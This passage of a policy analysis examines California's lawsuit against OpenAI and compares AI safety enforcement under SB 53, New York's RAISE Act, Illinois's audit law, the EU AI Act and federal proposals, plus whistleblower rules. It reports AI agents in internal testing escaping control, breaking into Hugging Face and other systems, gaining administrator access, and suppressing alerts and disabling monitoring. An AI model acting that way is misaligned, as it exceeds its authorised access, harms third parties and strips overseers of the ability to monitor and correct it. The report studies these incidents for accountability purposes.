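The allegation about constant oversight looks stronger. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If staff understood what they were seeing and carried on testing, that would be bad for the company. If they didn't understand it, the oversight was poor, and a promise of constant oversight may still have misled people. Much depends on exactly what OpenAI said and when, since a court may find that no reasonable person would rely on a vague assurance about taking safety seriously.

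#### Where SB 53 fits in

Neither the caption nor the introduction to the complaint mentions SB 53.

Some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI didn't comply with its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. He also alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, which SB 53 forbids if they concern catastrophic risk.

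But an internal policy isn't necessarily part of a published framework, and Bonta would have to connect the statements to SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about risks of any size and offers remedies that SB 53 doesn't mention. So Bonta's choice to sue under that law doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, and he could still raise a breach of SB 53 as part of the unfair competition claim.

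#### Public nuisance

In California, a public nuisance harms the health of a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, or interferes with their comfortable enjoyment of life or property. The state can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to abate it, meaning to stop it or clean it up. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet.

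The claim seems to be the first by a US state to apply nuisance law to AI agents in internal testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law shouldn't cover the marketing of a lawful product.

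Bonta has one advantage over the plaintiffs in those cases, because OpenAI wasn't selling the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They in effect escaped from its premises and damaged someone else's property, which is more like a leak from a chemical plant than the sale of a product. But lead paint was still on people's walls when the courts ruled, while the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so the state will probably have to show that the danger continues despite the changes OpenAI has made since then.

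This may be why Bonta describes other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked informational websites and foreign government databases that held health information. In another alleged incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

#### What the state wants

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

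The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents, and held both OpenAI defendants responsible for each one, the maximum penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the court could instead count misleading communications, as another California court did in the pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson. If it found 240,000 violations, as that court did, the penalty could be up to $1.2 billion for the two defendants combined. A judge could set a much lower rate per violation, and nobody has yet established how many misleading communications there were, if any.

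California may have difficulty recovering profits because an internal test generates no revenue. The state would have to connect OpenAI's income to the alleged violations, perhaps by arguing that customers bought its products because of false assurances about safety.

The court order could matter more than the money. SB 53 lets OpenAI choose its own safeguards, but a judge could require specific ones, such as better isolation of tests or human review of warning signs. If OpenAI ignored the order, it would be in contempt of court.

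### The promises from the 2025 restructuring

Bonta already had a safety agreement with OpenAI when he sued. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. As attorney general, Bonta supervises charities in California, and he could have challenged the reorganisation because OpenAI had started as a non-profit and the Foundation's stake in the business was a charitable asset. He agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments that OpenAI set out in a memorandum of understanding.

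The main commitments on safety were these:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee at the Foundation oversees safety practices, and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about safety.
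- The company must keep taking steps to reduce the risks its technology poses to teenagers and others.

These go beyond a duty to disclose, because a committee that can stop a product has more power over the company than an official who receives a report about it. Kolter's access also lets at least one person outside the company's board see information that the public can't.

The arrangement has some weaknesses, however. When it began, all the other members of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board. The committee's strongest power is over releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, but the public has no way to know what it was told about the test or whether it objected.

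A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wants Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. In a press release, the Economic Security Project asks him to evaluate whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments and whether the Foundation's structure gives it enough independence.

The lawsuit could help answer that. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is roughly what the first commitment was supposed to prevent. The caption cites no charity law, so the agreement doesn't seem to be a main ground of the case. But if he proves the allegation, he will have a strong reason to reopen the agreement.

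### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. That would leave at least 54 undisclosed, or about two thirds. Mills describes the 80 incidents as undisclosed, which conflicts with Xinhua's account.

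The gap doesn't show that OpenAI broke a disclosure law. If an attack by 700 agents on another company fell below SB 53's threshold, most of the other incidents probably did too. The two counts might also define incidents differently, since they range in severity from an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have to one breaking into a database.

The gap could still support the claim that OpenAI misled people. A company that publishes a list of incidents may lead readers to think the list is more or less complete. Whether OpenAI gave that impression depends on how it described the 27 incidents.

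Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. He alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of and answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. If he is right, the state had a total from OpenAI but few of the internal records needed to understand it.

#### OpenAI's reply

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so, which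 is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

On the day of the lawsuit, according to Mills, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

The objection about being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their AI systems gained unauthorized access to other organisations' computers. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He would have had less evidence against a competitor that found the same problem and didn't disclose it. If companies conclude that voluntary reports mainly help the people who sue them, they will publish fewer.

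But OpenAI's statements could have been misleading even though other companies had problems too. If the whole industry has trouble controlling agents, promising the public that tests were under strict control would, if anything, be riskier.

The case is only a few weeks old, and a defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days after being served to respond, so OpenAI's full legal defence may not appear until at least mid-December. Bonta repeated his main accusation in his newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

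### What a subpoena adds to a disclosure law

Under SB 53, OpenAI decides whether an event is a critical safety incident and then writes the report. With a subpoena, the attorney general chooses the questions and can ask about events far below the reporting threshold.

The legal standard for issuing an investigative demand is low. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency can investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that nobody is breaking the law. California courts follow the same approach. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably relevant and not be too vague. Bonta therefore didn't need evidence of a violation to demand OpenAI's records.

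Alabama's demand, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), shows how much a state can ask for. It has 16 requests, and among other things OpenAI had to:

- name everyone involved in the attack or in the testing that led to it
- describe the safety measures for that testing and produce all documents about them
- name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of any model testing, and produce the related documents
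- produce all documents about any other unauthorized intrusion by its models

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state about employees' concerns. Records of those concerns would be especially useful in a case about misleading statements, because they could show that employees had warned the company before it reassured the public.

Alabama also asked for earlier versions of each document, so OpenAI couldn't hand over only the final draft. If a document no longer existed, the company had to explain who destroyed it, when and why. Someone at OpenAI also had to swear that the search was complete and that the company had withheld nothing except legally privileged material. Anyone who knowingly signs a false statement of that kind risks prosecution, whereas SB 53 penalizes only the developer.

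#### The limits

An investigator with a subpoena depends on the company to search its own files, whereas an audit right would let officials look for themselves. A subpoena for documents may turn up nothing if employees discussed a problem aloud or the company didn't keep the test logs. The state can also question people under oath, but it has to know whom to ask.

Legal privilege is another obstacle, because companies can generally withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. A company that expects a lawsuit may put its lawyers in charge of the internal investigation, which can make some of the most useful documents harder to obtain. Alabama required OpenAI to list everything it withheld as privileged and explain why, so the state would at least know what to dispute.

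A company can also answer slowly or incompletely. The attorney general can then ask a judge to order it to comply, and the judge can hold it in contempt if it disobeys. That takes time, and the two sides often negotiate over the scope of the demand first. Suing gives Bonta another way to get the records, because he can now demand documents and question OpenAI's staff as part of the case, with a judge to settle disputes.

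California law generally forbids officials to reveal private records they obtain by subpoena, except in legal proceedings and a few other situations, so the public may not learn what investigators find. The public learned of the 80 incidents because Bonta put the number in a complaint. If he had settled quietly, it might have stayed secret. A law requiring developers to publish such incidents would have informed everyone at the same time, including other companies whose systems might be at risk.

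The biggest limit is that someone must first suspect there is something to ask about. Bonta opened his investigation after Hugging Face had caught the agents and announced it publicly. According to Mission Local, Reuters connected OpenAI in September to an earlier incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website. Nobody had publicly made that connection for about four months.

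## Powers to inspect and audit in New York, Illinois and the European Union

Annual audits and routine checks by a regulator can find false statements that nobody suspected, while a subpoena is most useful to someone who already suspects something. New York decided not to require such checks, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028, and the European Commission can examine models itself.

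The New York and Illinois laws copy much of SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Both require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The table compares how the two states enforce these duties.

| | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start on January 1, 2028 |
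| Who administers it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same |
| Who receives incident reports | The new office, within 72 hours | The agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours |
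| Private right of action | None | None |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year |
| Who sees the audit | Not applicable | The public and the state get a redacted copy |

### New York dropped its strongest checks

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and signed the new version in March 2026. She had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new version is much closer to California's law.

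The rewrite removed two provisions that would have helped to expose a false claim about testing. Under the 2025 version, as described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers had to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The attorney general could also demand the unredacted safety protocol. Neither provision is in the current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. An early version also required outside audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of the audit requirement to months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

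The new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' reports, a job the original bill gave to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department regulates banks and insurers, so it has plenty of experience checking up on companies, but the RAISE Act doesn't give the office any power to inspect an AI developer. The attorney general can sue over a false report but may not see the incident reports, because the office only has to consider passing them on.

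New York did add a register. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its addresses, main owners and contacts, and paid its share of the cost of running the law. The office publishes a list of developers that have filed, and can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing or leaving false information uncorrected. Illinois has almost the same system.

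The lack of a register badly weakened New York City's hiring law. Nobody knew which employers it covered, so a missing audit did not show that an employer had broken the law. With a public list of large AI developers, anyone can check whether each of them has published a framework.

The office can also write rules that require more reporting or publication. It could perhaps use this power to restore the duty to keep detailed test records. Outside audits would be harder to impose this way, because a developer would argue in court that an audit is more than a report and that the legislature had already rejected audits.

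### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor has to check whether the developer complied with section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks and transparency reports and the ban on false statements. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the developer told the truth about its safety work. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident, because that duty is in section 15.

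The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each
- the quality of the developer's internal controls, including whether it gave senior staff real authority over compliance
- how the auditor did the work and what kind of information they reviewed
- any conflicts of interest

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. These should normally include test logs. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model itself, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue for it.

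#### Who gets the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Both offices can also ask for access to the report, but the law lets the developer redact that copy too, so neither has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The law nevertheless exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general could probably subpoena the report during an investigation. It should still exist then, because the developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

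A bigger weakness is that the auditor mostly measures the company against its own promises. SB 53 already gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, and yearly audits might strengthen it. The assessment of internal controls partly compensates for this, since an auditor can criticise a company that has no reliable way of knowing which tests it ran.

Illinois also prevents developers from replacing its audit with something weaker. As in California, a developer can choose to follow a federal standard that the state has approved, but Illinois can approve only a standard that requires outside audits at least roughly as strict as its own. Congress could still override the whole law.

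### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

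The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period until August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Companies send most of their safety documents to the Commission's AI Office and publish much less. The office therefore sees more than an American attorney general would, though outsiders may see less.

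#### Requesting documents

The European Commission normally starts with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can ask a developer for the documentation that the act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, even without evidence of a violation. The request must set a deadline and warn the developer about the fines for misleading answers.

#### Evaluating the model

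Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents aren't enough. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the act's panel of scientific experts.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for all the access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off logs of what the evaluators do, which prevents the company from learning what they are looking for.

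None of the US laws on frontier AI goes nearly this far. Still, the power covers models and documents, and doesn't let officials search a company's offices, which the Commission can do in competition cases.

#### Demanding changes

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with the act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

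In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage, it can temporarily keep a model off the market.

#### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Fines apply only to intentional or negligent violations. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet.

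The same maximum applies to a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these violations, but the current text does not include it. A lower maximum would have been a mistake, because a company that had committed a serious violation could have reduced its potential fine by obstructing the investigation.

The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The company can then challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and that period restarts whenever it takes a step such as requesting documents, up to a limit of ten years. In the Woodcrest case, EPA lost the penalties for two of the three missing years because it started late, whereas the Commission could have restarted the period by sending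 a letter requesting documents.

#### The Digital Omnibus and the first requests

The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the powers over general-purpose models.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on their developer's own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT seems to be an example. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

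The AI Office has already used its power to request information, asking more than 30 model developers about their security and copyright practices, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The office doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these rules.

Asking everyone the same questions is a sensible way to begin because it doesn't depend on complaints, whereas enforcement of New York City's hiring law mostly did. But the AI Office says it prefers to talk to developers first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves formal powers for cases where these aren't sufficient.

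The office may not have the staff for much more. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He also points out that the Commission opened a case against X within months of starting to enforce its social media law in 2023, but fined nobody in the first year.

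### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Code of Practice is a voluntary, detailed guide to how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but Meta refused to sign.

A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the act, but it must find its own way to show that it complies. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will get more trust, while other companies should expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in greater detail. Signing therefore makes an investigation less burdensome and perhaps less likely.

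Signing the code also makes a company's duties more specific. The act sets a general requirement for developers to assess systemic risks, while the code names four that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory that never assessed one of these would find it hard to argue that it didn't know it had to.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the code, but it isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the fine. A company that mostly kept its commitments would presumably get a lower fine, but one that signed the code and ignored it might get little credit, or even a higher fine than if it had never signed.

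The extra trust also carries some risk, because a company that plans to mislead the regulator has a good reason to sign if signing means fewer questions. The arrangement works only if the AI Office checks signatories too.

### One false statement under three laws

Suppose that in 2028 a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue releases a model in New York, Illinois and the EU. The developer promised in its framework to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It states in the model's system card that it ran this test, but it never did.

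| | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could find out without a tip | Probably nobody outside the company | The auditor | The AI Office |
| How | The attorney general could subpoena records, but would need a reason to look | The auditor can ask for the test records | The Commission can request the records and then examine the model |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million or $4 million | $2 million or $4 million | $600 million |

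The state penalties assume two violations, one for breaking the framework and one for lying. The limits depend on the word "subsequent", whose meaning is uncertain. If it just means the second violation, the limits are $1 million for the first and $3 million for the second. If it means a violation after the company has already lost a case, the limit is $1 million for each.

In New York, the false statement would probably go undetected unless an employee reported it. The new office could ask all large developers for their test records only if it had first written a rule requiring them, so it would have to anticipate the need.

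In Illinois, the auditor should find the problem fairly easily by asking to see the test results. But the audit happens only once a year, so the false statement could stay online for many months while the developer sells the model. The developer might also try to redact the finding. It can't lawfully hide a missing test just to avoid embarrassment, but it could claim that details about a biological weapons test would endanger public safety. It would have to justify the redaction, and the attorney general could then demand the full report.

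The EU's rules on general-purpose models don't include a ban on false public statements like the one in the state laws. The Commission would instead have to show that a company failed to assess a risk it was required to assess. Sending the Commission invented test results would be a separate violation.

Examining the model would give only limited evidence of whether the company lied about its testing. If the Commission's experts ran the missing test, they would learn whether the model is dangerous, but not whether the company had checked. Their results would be good evidence of a lie mainly if they differed greatly from those the company reported.

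The Commission might also hear about the problem from a customer that builds its own product on the model and might notice it giving answers that the supposed test should have caught. The customer can complain formally, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

The penalties differ even more than the powers. In the SB 53 example, a week's delay to finish a test cost a company of this size about $38 million, so a $4 million penalty is again too small to make it wait. With the maximum EU fine of $600 million, lying becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of paying exceeds about 6%. But the Commission would probably impose much less, and at a tenth of the maximum the chance would have to exceed about 64%.

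### Objections to mandatory audits

#### Cost

Audits take money and staff time, but Illinois requires them only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If an audit costs $5 million, which is a guess and probably a high one, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.025% for the company in the example.

The objection would be stronger if a dozen states each demanded a different audit. States could avoid this by accepting one another's audits, and Illinois has taken a step toward that by being willing to accept an equivalent federal standard. A yearly audit also doesn't delay individual releases.

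#### Trade secrets

Auditors see material that competitors and foreign governments would want. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the company's premises, keep what they learn confidential, and take no notes or copies. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators added protections for proprietary information in response to concerns from parties including Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

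These protections may be too strong. Auditors normally keep working papers so that someone else can check how they reached their conclusions. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to keep such records, and a developer with something to hide could use the protections as an excuse to make the audit difficult. The law does require the auditor to describe the information they reviewed, so an honest auditor could at least complain in the report.

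The worry is more serious in the EU, because the Commission can ask for a model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights from an evaluator could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Commission has to consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and can ask only for access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. For most evaluations, working on the developer's own computers would be safer than taking a copy of the weights.

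#### Too few qualified auditors

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that doesn't exist yet. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed its own rules, but have little expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI testing organisations have that expertise, but mostly test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research ties to the developers. Illinois has no licence for auditors and no body that can discipline bad ones.

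The authors run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if such a profession grew. They support the law and compare the situation to the early days of electricity. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in 1894, when few people understood the technology, and expertise developed as demand for testing grew.

The claim that the law forbids the ties between testing organisations and developers seems to overstate the problem. The law forbids either party to have a "financial interest" in the other, which clearly covers owning shares but much less clearly covers a joint research paper or an earlier contract to test a model.

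There is also some time to prepare, since legislators moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028. California's new register of AI auditors may help too. Much of the work also isn't very technical. An auditor needs rare expertise to judge whether a test for biological weapons was any good, but finding out whether the test took place mostly requires access and persistence.

#### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

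The most convincing objection is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues published the results of a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants then polluted less.

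Illinois has kept the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, but with some safeguards that may help, such as a named lead auditor who signs an at least partly public report. New York City's hiring law shows why publication matters. Several employers there paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, which would be illegal for an Illinois developer.

A better fix would be for the state to assign the auditors and pay them from the fees it already collects from developers. In the EU, the Commission similarly appoints the experts for its evaluations, and must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

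### Three federal proposals

The US government already tests some models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House considered making such reviews compulsory in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, but the order it issued in June created only a voluntary system.

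Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. The proposals, none of which is law, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue.

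- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Under the state laws, a company that makes a false statement about a test can still release its model and argue about the test later. The MONITOR Act would require the company to get approval first, so officials could refuse to let it sell the model until they had seen the test results.

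The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could do more about the false claim in the example than anyone in New York or Illinois. An evaluator working at the company could notice before the system card came out that nobody had run the test, whereas an auditor might find out a year later. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar by keeping inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

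Much would depend on details such as whether evaluators could attend internal meetings, read test logs without asking, and report to the regulator without the company's approval. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also adopt its views, so the government would probably have to rotate them. It would also need to hire experts whom the same companies can pay far more.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position might have a clearer right to sue. The government could require limits on how fast a developer's models become more capable. But most of the measures would take effect only 18 months after the law passed, and developers may release several generations of models in that time.

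## Whistleblower protection for AI company employees

If a company lies about a safety test, its employees are usually the first to know, and they may be the only people who can prove it. Until 2024, OpenAI gave people who left the company a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity and asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a US Senate committee in September 2024 that anyone who refused would lose all their equity, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The agreement also forbade employees to tell anyone they had signed it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing about safety had no complaints or wasn't allowed to make any.

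The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he hadn't known about the equity clause and was embarrassed by it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and soon released most former employees from the promise.

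In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that bar staff from criticising the company over risks, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

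A month later, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before telling federal regulators anything confidential. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

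Under an SEC rule, no one, including a private company, may stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive any whistleblower rewards. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced a case against OpenAI.

### Dangers that break no law

The SEC's rule is little help to someone who thinks a model is dangerous but has no evidence that anyone misled investors. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, has a similar gap. It covers every industry, but it protects only employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the law.

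In most industries, it isn't a big problem if whistleblower law protects only employees who report illegal conduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that a safety hazard in an established industry is likely to violate some existing rule, so the law already protects whoever reports it. Few such rules applied to AI companies. An engineer who believed in 2024 that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon might have been right about the danger and still have had no protection, because releasing the model was legal.

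Some laws avoid this problem by protecting reports of danger as well as crimes. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways do this, and so does California's health care law. New York's general whistleblower law covers any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the state will rely on it to protect AI company employees.

### What SB 53 protects

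SB 53 added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection, one for what the law calls "covered employees" and one for all other employees.

| Who makes the report | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A violation of SB 53, such as a false safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
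| Any other employee | Not protected | Protected by the general law |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected, unless a court treats them as an employee |

A covered employee is one who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It isn't clear how many people that includes, and on a narrow reading it would be only part of the safety team. However, the definition of a critical safety incident in this chapter is slightly wider than the one for companies' incident reports, because it includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes only property damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security could therefore qualify.

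A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53's usual threshold of more than 50 people harmed or $1 billion of damage applies. The institute worries that this threshold will deter employees from reporting, since they can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of model might hurt. A risk of 49 deaths wouldn't count, and a cyberattack directed by a human wouldn't count regardless of its size.

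#### Who can receive a report

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or posts a warning online, even in an emergency.

Developers also can't use a contract to stop covered employees from making these reports. An agreement like OpenAI's couldn't lawfully keep a safety researcher from calling the attorney general, though it might still forbid public criticism of the company. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention threats to take back equity. A court could well treat such a threat against a current employee as retaliation, but the law doesn't make clear whether it covers former employees.

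#### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report problems anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

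These records could be very useful in a case about false statements. If an employee used the channel in March to report that nobody had run a test, and the company claimed in June that the model had passed it, the attorney general could subpoena the report. The directors would also find it hard to say they hadn't known.

The Institute for Law & AI warns, however, that a company could often work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a small team can use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying. If the company then punished an employee who had acted in good faith but lacked reasonable cause, the employee would have no claim under SB 53.

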